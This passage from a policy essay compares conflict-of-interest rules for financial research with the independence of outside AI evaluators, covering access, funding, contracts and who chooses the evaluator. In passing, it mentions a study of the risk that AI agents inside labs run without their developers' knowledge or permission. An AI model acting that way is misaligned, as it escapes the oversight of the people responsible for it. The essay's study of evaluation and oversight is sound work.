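| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy, disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
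|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosing the conflict raised the advisers' suggestions by $4. The gap between the advisers' suggestions and the estimators' guesses grew by only about $2.50, so the estimators didn't discount the advice enough. Cain and colleagues suggest that some advisers may have exaggerated because they expected estimators to discount their suggestions, while others may have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned. The same researchers explored both explanations further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

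The results are mixed. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, because the students tended to undervalue the jars and the inflated advice partly cancelled this out. But individual guesses varied more, so the typical estimator was further from the truth. The increase in errors was statistically significant, but the fall in estimators' earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.052).

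The advisers were also anonymous students with no reputation to protect, whereas a lab that exaggerates might lose customers or break SB 53. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that some experiments find less harm when they include feedback, sanctions or professional norms. But they argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious the adviser is lying on purpose. A lab's testers are more likely to be sincere and slightly too optimistic, which is harder to correct for.

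Evidence from real investors is also mixed. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are small investors naive about incentives?*, used New York Stock Exchange trading records to study how investors reacted to analysts' recommendations. The working-paper version, *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, has the most detailed summary and treats large traders as institutions and small traders as individuals.

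| | Large traders | Small traders |
|---|---|---|
| After a "buy" | No unusual trading | Bought |
| After a "hold" | Sold | No unusual trading |
| When the analyst's bank had helped sell the company's shares | Discounted favourable ratings more | Made no distinction |

Large traders in effect read "buy" as "hold" and "hold" as "sell". Small traders took the words literally and earned poor returns as a result. A bank's role in selling shares is normally public, so small traders could have found out about the conflict. But the study didn't directly test a warning printed in the report itself, which would have been easier to notice.

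A large company with its own security team can probably discount a system card much as the institutions discounted analysts' ratings, but a small business choosing a model for its website probably can't. The small business might still benefit from the conflict statement if reviewers use it and pass on what matters.

### The argument for standard wording

Banks would like to disclose less detail. In a letter to FINRA on 18 June 2025, SIFMA, the main trade association for American brokers, investment banks and asset managers, proposed replacing the specific disclosures about fees, client relations, the bank's shareholdings and market-making with a standard statement (SIFMA 2025). Each bank would state that it and its affiliates "do and seek to do investment banking and other business" with the companies they cover, may own or trade those companies' shares, and have policies to keep research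 objective. Banks would add details only when they judged that a particular conflict was material.

SIFMA mainly argues that a payment can't sway an analyst who doesn't know about it. Information barriers already keep many of these facts from analysts, yet the bank must track them across the whole company, often with computer systems built for other purposes. SIFMA's *Form Meets Function* (2025) describes the targets as conflicts "analysts don't even know about". SIFMA also wanted more freedom over the price chart and the front page, and an exemption for analysts' shares in certain funds and accounts that someone else manages.

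The complaint about the burden of disclosure has some merit, because a long list of trivial relationships can hide the one that matters. But FINRA already exempts a bank from disclosing non-banking payments to its affiliates if it has policies to keep analysts and others who influence its reports from learning about the payments, and none of those people actually knows about them.

SIFMA also asked FINRA to drop the disclosure of pay based on banking revenues, arguing that Rule 2241 already bans such pay. This request is harder to defend, because the ban doesn't cover pay from general revenues that include banking fees, and readers learn about that pay from this disclosure.

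PIABA (2025), an association of lawyers who represent investors, answered the same FINRA consultation. It called the current disclosures "essential" but agreed that they could be shorter and easier to use. It wanted a summary of material conflicts at the start of each report, along with figures on the analyst's past performance.

The experiments don't clearly favour either side. Cain describes a test in which 112 students answered questions such as the size of the US population after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some students read a vague warning, modelled on the wording companies use, that the source might have been trying to influence them. Others read that the source wanted a high answer, or a low one. The suggestions strongly affected the students' answers. None of the warnings made a significant difference, and the specific ones did no better than the vague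 one.

PIABA's idea of publishing past performance is more promising, because it would show readers the size of past bias as well as its direction. Even this may not be enough, since in the coin experiment everyone learned the true values during the last three rounds and the estimators did no better. Cain cautions that three rounds may have been too few.

Specific disclosures are useful even if ordinary readers ignore them, because regulators, journalists and researchers can compare a bank's treatment of clients and non-clients only if they know which is which. Malmendier and Shanthikumar, for example, had to know which analysts worked for banks that had sold the company's shares. A standard sentence would be equally true of GoTo and of a company Merrill had never worked for, so it wouldn't help anyone make this kind of comparison. Nor would it help if a lab wrote in every system card that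 it "may have commercial relationships with evaluators".

FINRA has not adopted SIFMA's wording, and Rule 2241 still contains the detailed list. FINRA has since discussed its research rules with firms at a roundtable (FINRA, 2026).

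## Bans on inducements

Regulators ban some deals because they consider them too harmful to allow even with full disclosure. People often confuse two of these bans. Rule 2241 prohibits a bank from promising favourable research to win business. The EU's MiFID II rules prohibited a fund manager from accepting research as a perk for sending trades to a particular broker.

The American ban protects the research's readers, while the European one protected the fund manager's clients, whose money pays the broker. The European ban applied even if the research was completely honest.

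### Promises of favourable research

FINRA's provision (K) bans "explicit or implicit promises" of favourable research, a particular rating or specific content in return for business or pay. A banker who wants a company's business breaks the rule by hinting at a "buy" rating in return, or by promising that a report will leave out an embarrassing lawsuit. The ban covers business of any kind, not just investment banking.

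Provision (K) doesn't mention a promise simply to cover a company, so Merrill Lynch's agreement to start covering GoTo might have been acceptable, but a promise to rate GoTo 3-1 would not have been.

An implicit promise is hard to prove, and a bank may not need to make one. If it has rated every past client a "buy", the next client can expect the same. Provision (K) would do little good without the rules on pay and information barriers, which make it harder for the bank to deliver a favourable rating.

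### Research as a perk for sending trades

A pension fund might hire a fund manager, who buys and sells shares through brokers and pays their commission with the pension fund's money. Brokers traditionally included the cost of research in that commission, according to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's policy paper *Payment Optionality for Investment Research* (2024). The client therefore paid for research that the manager would otherwise have had to buy. This gave the manager a reason to choose a broker for its research even if another would have handled the trades better, and perhaps to trade more than the client needed.

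In a hypothetical example, a manager trades £100 million of shares for a client in a year and pays commission of 0.15%, or £150,000. Of that, £50,000 pays for the trading and £100,000 pays for research, but a single bill covers both.

From 2018, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2017/593* (2017), which supplements MiFID II, treated research as an inducement unless an investment manager paid for it with its own money or from a separate research account funded by an agreed charge to clients.

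| | One bundled commission | Two bills, manager pays for research | Two bills, client pays through a research account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | £150,000 for both | £50,000 | £50,000 |
| Research | Included above | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Client pays | £150,000 | £50,000 | £150,000 |
| Client pays if trading doubles | £300,000 | £100,000 | £200,000 |

The client saves most when the manager pays for research, unless the manager raises its own fees to compensate. But even with a research account, trading more no longer got the manager more research. The manager had to set a research budget based on what it needed and couldn't link the charge to the volume or value of trades. It had to refund any money left over or count it towards the next period's charge. Brokers had to quote a price for trading that reflected only the cost of trading.

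These rules are part of a wider ban. Article 12 of the same European Commission directive requires portfolio managers to pass on to clients any fees, commissions or other money that a third party pays them in connection with the service. Research is harder to pass on than cash, so it needed its own rules.

### Why Europe allowed joint payment again

Critics blamed unbundling for a decline in research, especially on smaller companies. In 2021 the EU let managers go back to paying for trading and research together when the research covered companies worth up to €1 billion. Most didn't, because they would have needed two invoicing systems, according to *The Long and Winding Road (Back) to Bundling* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. Few managers used a similar British option for companies worth less than £200 million.

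The UK and the EU then both allowed joint payment for research on companies of any size. The UK did so from 1 August 2024, at first for firms such as those that manage individual clients' portfolios. The FCA's *Investment research payment optionality for fund managers* (2025) extended the option to managers of pooled funds in May 2025. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2811* (2024) removed the EU's €1 billion limit with effect from 6 June 2026. Managers can still pay separately.

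Joint payment comes with conditions, which are stricter in the UK.

| | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of research | A set method for calculating it and identifying it separately | A method agreed with the broker for taking it into account in total charges |
| Notice to clients | How the manager uses joint payment, the main research services and types of provider, and the costs | Whether the manager pays jointly or separately, and its policy; yearly research costs on request, if known |
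| Quality check | At least yearly, along with a check that charges are reasonable | Yearly |
| Research budget | Reviewed at least yearly and based on need, not trading volume | No specific requirement for joint payment |
| Sharing costs among clients | Fairly, in line with the benefit to each | No specific requirement |
| Choosing a broker | Research can't count towards whether a broker gives the best result on a trade | General rules on acting in clients' interests |

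The British budget rule preserves much of what unbundling achieved. In the invented example, research should still cost about £100,000 if trading doubles, even though the client pays for research and trades together.

The EU relies more on the yearly check. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2026/374* (2026) requires managers to use "robust quality criteria" and to act if the research turns out to be poor. Some respondents to the consultation wanted stronger rules, but the Commission considered the quality requirements sufficient. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, had already decided against making managers compare each provider's research with its competitors' because it considered this too burdensome.

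One of the 11 respondents to the FCA's 2024 consultation on fund managers objected that joint payment was a return to the old system and could make research more expensive. Joint payment may still prove popular with managers. McCann FitzGerald cites a Deloitte finding that 87% of UK asset managers expect clients to fund at least half of research budgets indirectly within two years, up from 7% before the change.

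### What a lab can offer an evaluator

An outside evaluator of AI is in a similar position to a fund manager. Customers and the public rely on its judgement, while a lab can offer it things it wants. The danger is more direct than in fund management, because the evaluator is judging the very company that provides the benefits. At least six of these benefits could act as inducements:

- Early access lets an evaluator publish around a model's launch, when readers are most interested. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post about it.
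- Free computing credit saves an evaluator money. METR accepts no funding from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" from them, for its own research and engineering as well as evaluations. (Tokens are the units in which labs measure and charge for use of a model.)
- Grants could make an evaluator dependent on a lab. METR also refuses donations from employees of the leading labs. Apollo Research, another evaluator, accepts no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, according to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025).
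- Paid follow-up work rewards an evaluator that keeps its client happy. Apollo charges market rates and refuses any job where its pay depends on the result. Its published norms don't rule out repeat contracts.
- Publicity in a system card tells other labs and potential donors that a leading company trusts the evaluator.
- Job offers may tempt individual staff. METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", but a nonprofit can't match the shares a lab can offer. Apollo removes anyone with a financial interest in a lab from evaluations of that lab.

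Talks with a lab about a job don't clearly count as a "financial interest" under Apollo's policy, though someone who hopes to join a lab next month has more to lose from offending it than someone who owns a few of its shares. People also move from labs to evaluators, as did Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI in 2025 and now works at METR.

### How the need for access affects an evaluator

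METR has been unusually frank about the influence of access. In early 2026 it studied the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would start running without their developers' knowledge or permission. The labs provided their most capable internal models and much confidential information. Unlike in some earlier projects, they had no right to approve the public report.

According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR needed good relations with the labs, and this affected both the design of the project and smaller decisions. METR let any lab withdraw silently before approving the release of its confidential information. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between labs. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

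METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a weak claim is usually good practice. But METR might have been less strict about a weak claim that made a lab look good. A ban on payments would not have helped, since METR already takes none from labs.

On the other hand, METR has criticised a lab it depends on. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, and concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had supplied confidential material for that review, and it later gave a METR team the "employee-like access" used for an assessment in October. Anthropic evidently didn't cut METR off for its criticism, but it could have, and a small evaluator with one big client might not want to take that risk.

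An evaluator can avoid the problem by testing models that anyone can download. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations up to 22 September 2026, including 12 marked "Partnership" and three marked "No company involvement". Those three all covered downloadable models from the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen families. OpenAI and Anthropic don't let the public download their flagship models, so an outsider needs their permission for any test that goes beyond ordinary use.

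Even ordinary use can be risky for a critic. Stanford HAI's brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) summarises a review of seven major AI developers' policies, which found that none offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers and that the leading companies' terms of service prohibited much safety research. A researcher who tried to get past a model's safeguards could lose their account or face legal action. Some of these terms may have changed since.

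### Which benefits to ban

Provision (K) could apply to AI almost unchanged, and an honest evaluator would lose nothing under it. A lab couldn't ask for a particular finding, and an evaluator couldn't offer one, in return for access, money, credit, publicity or a job. The ban should also cover implicit promises, such as an evaluator advertising that none of its clients has ever had to delay a launch.

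A ban on all benefits to evaluators would fail because access to the model is itself a benefit. A fund manager who can't accept free research can buy it from someone else, but only the lab can provide its own unreleased model. If evaluators had to refuse early access, they could test a model only after customers had it. Under such a ban, SecureBio could not have warned OpenAI about the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra before launch.

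It makes more sense to treat each benefit according to whether the evaluator needs it for the test.

| Benefit | Suggested rule |
|---|---|
| Early access | Allow it on published terms |
| Computing credit | Allow it for the test; make the evaluator pay for other use |
| Grants and investments | Ban them from any lab the evaluator tests |
| Paid follow-up work | Ban offers that depend on the findings; disclose other contracts |
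| Publicity in a system card | Allow it, with a link to the evaluator's own summary |
| Job offers | Make staff disclose talks with the lab and leave the evaluation |

The rule on compute credits is a form of unbundling. An evaluator would get the credits it needed to test a model, but would pay the normal price to use that model for its other research or to write its software. Otherwise, an evaluator that published a harsh report could lose a subsidy for work unrelated to the lab.

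ESMA (2018) ruled that even a free trial of research was an inducement to a fund manager, but that a manager could accept one if the two sides agreed in advance what it covered and it lasted no more than three months. The manager also had to keep records, could give nothing in return, including an unusually large number of trades, and couldn't start another free trial with the same provider for 12 months. A lab could likewise offer credit that is limited to one named evaluation, capped at a stated amount, and expires when the work ends.

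Paying for everything else might be too expensive for a small nonprofit. Europe's retreat from unbundling suggests a fallback. The lab could provide general credit as long as the evaluator published the credit's value and an outsider checked each year whether the evaluator's work was still good. This would be weaker than separate payment, but better than driving small evaluators out of the field.

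Banning evaluators from ever joining a lab would also do more harm than good. Few people have the necessary skills, and many would avoid evaluation if it closed off the best-paid jobs in their field. Instead, an evaluator who is negotiating a job with a lab can work on a different lab's model in the meantime.

### Access on published terms

Early access is safest when labs can't easily use it as a reward or punishment. Labs currently have a lot of discretion. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, describes its members as arranging outside assessments "where appropriate". METR had no formal commitments on access when it wrote *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, and it called for evaluators to have them.

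A lab could publish terms like these:

1. Any evaluator that meets stated standards of skill, security and independence can apply. If there are too many applicants, someone outside the lab chooses.
2. Evaluators doing the same kind of test get the same versions of the model, the same amount of credit and the same number of days.
3. Access covers every major model for two years, so the lab can't wait for one report before deciding whether to allow the next.
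4. The lab can end access early only for listed reasons, such as a leak of confidential information. It must give the reason in writing, and the evaluator can appeal to someone outside the lab.
5. The lab can remove secrets from a report but can't change its conclusions. The evaluator can say what kind of material the lab removed.
6. If either side withdraws, both must say so publicly.

A lab can offer evaluators equal terms without showing all of them everything. Giving 20 organisations the kind of access METR had at Anthropic would greatly increase the risk of a leak. The lab could instead offer two levels of access, with ordinary testing open to many evaluators and confidential documents open to a few, as long as it treated everyone at the same level alike.

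A lab could also abuse its right to end access over a leak. OpenAI's dispute with Tomek Korbak shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge such cases. An appeal would help only if the person hearing it could see the confidential evidence.

A two-year guarantee might protect an incompetent evaluator as well as a critical one. A possible solution comes from the European rules on joint payment, which require fund managers to check the quality of research every year and act if it is poor. A lab shouldn't do this check itself, because it would have a reason to find fault with its harshest critic. Other evaluators could review the methods instead, ideally before they know the results.

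Labs may dislike the ban on silent withdrawal most, because it would make quitting embarrassing. But without it, a lab can join a project, see that the findings look bad and leave without anyone knowing. Under the terms of METR's study in early 2026, readers could not tell whether a fifth lab had done this.

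## Evaluations paid for by the company being evaluated

Even with a ban on buying favourable findings, honest evaluators still need income. METR refuses money from labs, while Apollo Research charges them. Finance has the same problem with issuer-sponsored research, where a company pays for research about itself. The EU has had a code of conduct for such research since 7 September 2026.

### The EU code, clause by clause

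Small companies sometimes pay for research on themselves because few banks cover them. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1092* (2026), which contains the code, says this kind of research hadn't developed in the EU because people didn't consider it objective enough. When ESMA drafted the code, it found only one national code to build on, a French charter.

Research firms can label a report "issuer-sponsored research" only if it meets the conditions in the European Commission's *The EU code of conduct for issuer-sponsored research* (2026). Investment firms must check that it does before passing it to clients under that label. They can consider an independent third party's opinion, but they remain responsible for the check.

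Even before anyone signs a contract, the research firm and its analysts can't promise the company favourable research. Analysts must stay out of sales talks and contract negotiations, although the company can talk to them to judge their expertise. The analysts on sponsored reports must be as well qualified as those who write the firm's other research, and have the same resources. This stops a firm from producing low-budget, flattering reports under a second brand.

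Clause 5 covers the contract itself:

- The first contract lasts at least two years, and each renewal at least one.
- The company can leave early only for objective reasons, such as research that is systematically late. It can't leave because it dislikes the content or the recommendation.
- No part of the fee can depend on the content.
- The company pays at least half of the yearly fee as soon as possible after signing, and again on each anniversary.

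These terms depend on each other. Banning the company from ending a contract over a report's content would give the evaluator little protection if contracts lasted only a month, because the company could let the contract expire. A two-year contract would also offer little protection if the company could withhold the whole fee until it saw the report.

The company can't review a draft that contains a recommendation or target price, even to check the facts. The one exception is a review to verify that the research firm is meeting its legal obligations. The company also can't take any action against the firm, its employees or its subcontractors to influence the research.

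The published report must carry the label on every page. A short summary shows whether the company paid for all or part of the research and whether it had any other contract with the research firm in the past 12 months. If the company provided more than 5% of the firm's revenue in the previous financial year, the summary must give the percentage. The report must be free to the public when the company pays the full cost, but the firm can reserve it for investors if they share the cost.

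Analysts must also make sure that journalists they deal with are regularly reminded of the sponsorship. This is sensible, because a journalist may quote an analyst without opening the report.

The research firm must try to update the report after important news. If the research stops meeting the code, the firm must relabel it "marketing communication" as soon as it finds out.

The main weakness is that the company still chooses the research firm and decides whether to renew. An analyst may therefore write more favourably as the two-year contract nears its end. The list of reasons for ending the contract early is also open-ended, so a company that dislikes a report could cite delays as grounds for ending it. The code is three months old, so it is too early to know whether investors will trust the label.

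### What counts as independent in America

FINRA's fact-checking rule, provision (N) of Rule 2241, sets a similar limit on what the subject company can review, whoever pays for the research.

FINRA also defines "independent third-party research", meaning research that a bank distributes but someone else wrote. The author must meet two conditions:

1. The author has no affiliation, business relationship or contract with the bank that is reasonably likely to influence the content.
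2. The author decides on the content without any input from the bank.

The definition of an independent report covers only the author's ties to the bank that distributes it. A report paid for by the company it covers could therefore count as independent if its author had no such ties. This gap would matter less in AI, because a lab that publishes an evaluator's findings in its system card is both the distributor and the subject.

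METR's unpaid summary for Claude Mythos 5.2 would probably meet the first condition but fail the second, because Anthropic could edit the draft. METR's sign-off on the final text is some protection, but FINRA's definition, which finance has used for years, allows no input at all.

### Who pays AI evaluators

METR is funded mainly by donations. Its supporters include foundations, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract to help the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. A lab that dislikes one of METR's assessments can cut off METR's access and free computing credit, but not the salaries of METR's staff.

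Donations can also bias an evaluator. Donors who fund research on the dangers of AI are presumably worried about them, so an evaluator that kept finding nothing wrong might struggle to raise more money. This bias is at least the opposite of the one that a lab's money creates, and the public benefits from hearing from evaluators with different funders.

Apollo Research has moved closer to the structure of a bank. Apollo Research (2026) announced in *Apollo Research is becoming a PBC* that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. It raised money from investors and set up a separate team to sell tools for monitoring AI agents. It planned to offer these tools first to companies "at the frontier of AI agent development or usage", which could include labs whose models it evaluates.

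An evaluator that hopes to sell monitoring software to a lab has much the same conflict as an analyst whose bank hopes to run a company's next share sale. Apollo's published norms, which predate the change by two months, rule out grants and investments from the labs it evaluates but don't mention product sales. Apollo has reserved a board seat for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and can put the mission first. That director should help with major decisions but is unlikely to notice if a salesperson asks an evaluator to soften a paragraph.

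The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department and doesn't need fees from labs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had over 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding. Its independence isn't quite complete, because OpenAI has given a grant to the institute's fund for alignment research. The conflict is minor, since the money goes to outside researchers and not the institute's own testers, but a bank would have to disclose a payment like that in its reports.

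Commercial testers rely more directly on labs. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers all its outside assessors compensation, through direct payment, subsidised use of its models, or both. It also says that no payment depends on the results and that some assessors decline. Paying assessors is reasonable, since good testing is expensive and few organisations have METR's donors. But OpenAI didn't publish the amounts, so outsiders can't tell which evaluators could afford to lose it as a customer.

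Evaluators could publish such figures themselves. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists every donation of at least $70,000, with its date and often its purpose. The list includes $22.7 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Epoch has good reason to be thorough after the dispute over FrontierMath.

### What a lab can review or block

OpenAI also published excerpts from its contracts, so they can be compared with the EU code. Under one excerpt, an evaluator can use its work in non-commercial research but must get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. OpenAI says its reviews are meant to protect confidential information and check facts, but the published clause doesn't limit it to those grounds. As the clause is worded, OpenAI could refuse approval because it disliked the conclusion.

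The contract treats nearly everything as confidential, including the evaluator's own work, the outputs of unreleased models, and the terms of the contract itself. An evaluator bound by it would need OpenAI's permission to tell readers about the confidentiality clause. The EU code, by contrast, requires a research firm to give a summary of its agreement to investment firms that ask for one.

Another, more generous excerpt ends most confidentiality duties after two years, except for trade secrets, and lets researchers publish non-commercial findings about the publicly released version of a model without approval. This is useful to academics, but customers want the findings when the model comes out. A pre-release version may also differ from the released one, as SecureBio found with GPT-6.2 Astra.

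OpenAI has approved the publication of several outside reports, including METR's on GPT-5 and Apollo's on the earlier o1 model. These approvals don't show whether OpenAI blocked other reports, or what evaluators left out because they expected an objection, though its reviews may well be harmless in most cases.

A lab can protect its secrets without having approval over an evaluator's conclusions. In METR's study of four labs in early 2026, each lab received a private report and then decided only which non-public evidence METR could publish.

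The UK AI Security Institute puts informing governments ahead of informing customers. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes its mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of the most capable models. Brundage and colleagues note that the institute publishes more about its methods and findings than most government testers, though still a limited amount. A minister may therefore learn of a serious weakness that a hospital buying the model never hears about. There are sometimes good security reasons for this, but it means that government testing can't fully replace public evaluations.

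### AEF-1 and the "Frontier AI Auditing" paper

Eight organisations, including METR, SecureBio and the research institute RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum terms for agreements between labs and evaluators. According to Brundage and colleagues, an evaluator's pay can't depend on the results under the standard, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a lab.

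AEF-1 would fill some of the gaps that Staufer and colleagues found in evaluation reports, but the forum can only recommend it, and an evaluator that insists on it may lose the contract to one that doesn't. FINRA is also an industry body, but a broker that ignores its rules can lose the right to do business.

The *Frontier AI Auditing* paper proposes stricter terms. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, now runs AVERI, an organisation that promotes independent audits of AI labs. The paper's main proposals on independence are:

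- Lead auditors own no shares in the lab, and everyone else on the audit discloses any they have.
- No single client provides a large share of the auditor's revenue.
- Auditors keep audits strictly apart from consulting and other services.
- People wait for a cooling-off period before moving between a lab and its auditor, in either direction.
- Standard contracts make it harder for labs to shop around for a friendly auditor.

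The revenue proposal is the hardest to meet. In other industries, the usual warning level is a single client providing 10% or 15% of an auditor's yearly fees. An evaluator that worked only for labs would need ten equally large customers to keep each one at 10%, and there are barely ten frontier labs. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, and that evaluators could also work for other AI companies. The EU's 5% threshold is less demanding because it only triggers disclosure.

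If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many of the few available experts, the paper would let a recent lab employee do a narrow technical job as a subcontractor but not lead the audit. This seems a fair compromise, provided the lead auditor really is in charge. The paper also suggests making lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved financial audits.

An auditor with no financial ties to a lab could still reach the wrong answer if the lab controlled all the evidence. Brundage and colleagues describe four "AI Assurance Levels", based on how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the lab tells them. At the highest, they could rule out major deception by the lab, but nobody yet knows how to do this in practice.

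Findings can also go out of date. The paper recommends that each finding state the conditions it depends on, such as the version of the model and its safeguards, and lapse when those conditions change. A lab that updated its model could then no longer quote an audit of the earlier version. This recommendation goes further than the EU's relabelling rule, which applies when research no longer meets the code.

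The paper has its own conflict of interest, since several co-authors work for METR, Apollo and other evaluators that could gain business if audits became routine. That doesn't make its proposals wrong, and most would put more restrictions on auditors than they face now.

### An evaluator with an $800,000 contract

Suppose an evaluator had revenue of $10 million last year and signs a contract with a lab for $800,000 a year. If the lab followed the EU code, the contract would last at least two years and be worth at least $1.6 million. The lab would pay at least $400,000 at signature and another $400,000 on the first anniversary. The evaluator's reports would disclose that the contract equals 8% of its revenue.

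Suppose the lab instead buys four separate tests a year at $200,000 each and pays for each one on delivery. The yearly total is the same, but the evaluator's position is much weaker because the lab can drop the other seven tests planned over the two years if the first report is harsh.

| | Contract under the EU code | Separate tests |
|---|---|---|
| Paid at signature | $400,000 | Nothing |
| Income the lab can withdraw after a harsh first report | None for two years | $1.4 million |
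| Disclosure of dependence | 8% of revenue | None required by law |
| Review of conclusions before publication | Banned | Depends on the contract |
| Access to the report | Free to the public | Depends on the contract |
| Lab's next chance to change evaluator | After two years | Before the next test |

The second column is closer to how testing works now. SecureBio, for example, had less than three weeks between receiving GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report. An evaluator in that position may have another model to test within months, but that depends on the lab asking again.

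If the evaluator's revenue had been $17 million, the same contract would have been 4.7% of it, below the 5% threshold, and readers would not have been told about it. The EU code also counts other revenue related to the company, but doesn't make clear whether to add everything together. AI evaluators could avoid both problems by disclosing the percentage for every lab that pays them.

A two-year contract would also suit a newer style of testing, in which evaluators work inside labs with the same access as employees. Apollo Research called for this in September 2026, arguing that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo would probably benefit commercially from the change, but its argument is good. Evaluators who work inside a lab for months need more protection from the lab than those who visit for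 two weeks.

A long contract could tie a lab for two years to an evaluator whose tests are easy to pass, and the lab might not object. The EU code lets a company end its contract if research arrives late, but its examples don't include poor research delivered on time. If other evaluators judged the evaluator's work to be poor, that could count as an objective reason to end the contract.

### The case against letting labs choose

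Even under a perfect contract, the lab still chooses the evaluator. It can get a favorable evaluation without bribing anyone by choosing an honest evaluator whose methods happen to be lenient.

The Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to proposals for governments to license private verifiers to certify labs. Under most of these proposals, the labs would select and pay the verifiers. Verifiers would then compete to please labs, and strict ones could lose customers. Supporters of the proposals argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than officials do, and that competition will keep their standards up to date.

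Illinois has passed a law with this weakness. From 1 January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). This is much better than no audit, because labs can't avoid scrutiny altogether, but it would be better still if someone other than the lab commissioned the audits.

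There are arguments for letting labs choose their evaluators. Labs know which evaluators can keep a secret, and they have some reason to want competent ones, because an undetected fault could cost them far more than an audit. METR was also blunt about Anthropic's February risk report, though that is weak evidence of how an evaluator would behave if losing a lab's contract meant laying people off.

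Brundage and colleagues wanted labs and evaluators to make progress on other payment models by the end of 2026. They didn't recommend a particular one, because there was little evidence on which works best. The main candidates are insurers, common funds and random assignment.

### Insurers

A law could require each lab to buy insurance against serious harm from its models. The insurer, not the lab, would then choose and pay the evaluator. An insurer wants an accurate evaluation because it loses money if the evaluation is wrong.

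Suppose an insurer covers a lab for $1 billion. If an evaluator puts the chance of a full claim at 0.1% a year, the expected annual cost is $1 million, and the premium will be a little higher. If the real chance is 1%, the expected cost is $10 million, and the insurer loses about $9 million a year on average. The insurer would therefore be sensible to pay quite a lot for a stricter evaluator.

Insurers might also improve safety across the industry. An essay published by the Institute for Law and AI draws a comparison with fire insurance. One homeowner has little reason to protect the neighbours from fire, but a company that insures the whole street benefits from protecting every house. The essay's author works for an AI insurance start-up, though that doesn't change the logic of the argument.

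Insurers currently know very little about AI risk. They can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS adds that cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature, and that insurers never developed a good way to verify customers' security. Labs may release dozens more models before insurers learn to price the risk of any model.

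Insurance also works worst for the largest risks. In the example, the insurer never pays more than $1 billion, so it has no financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost $1 billion or $100 billion. And since disasters are rare, a careless insurer could collect premiums for years before anyone noticed. The law would also have to stop labs from buying cover from insurers they own, because a lab that did so would again be paying its own evaluator.

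### Pooled funds

Labs could instead pay into a common fund that hires evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes such a fund and suggests that the Frontier Model Forum start it. The forum already brings the labs together, so it could move quickly. But it is the labs' industry body, so a fund under its control would let labs choose their evaluators as a group. An evaluator that upset one lab might lose work from all of them.

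The Global Settlement, which made banks buy independent research for their customers, offers a better model. For five years, each bank had to contract with at least three independent research firms. An independent consultant acceptable to the regulators had the final say over which research the bank bought.

The comparison isn't exact, because the banks' research was about other companies and not the banks themselves. A lab has a stronger reason to want a lenient evaluator than a bank had to want a favorable report on General Motors, so it is even more important that someone other than the lab chooses the evaluator. The fund's managers shouldn't work for a lab or own shares in one, and each lab should commit its money for several years, so it can't withdraw the money after a bad report.

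Cost wouldn't be a serious obstacle. A fund of $100 million a year would be larger than the commitments METR raised in six months and equal to about 0.12% of what Anthropic raised in its IPO. Dividing the bill would be harder. Equal shares would burden small developers. Shares based on revenue would make the biggest labs pay for tests of their competitors' models, but they seem fairer, since a widely used model can do more harm.

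Governments could also collect a levy to fund evaluations, or large customers such as banks and hospitals could pay for them. Customers have the same interest in honest findings as investors who buy independent stock research, but each customer would prefer that the others paid.

### Random assignment in Gujarat

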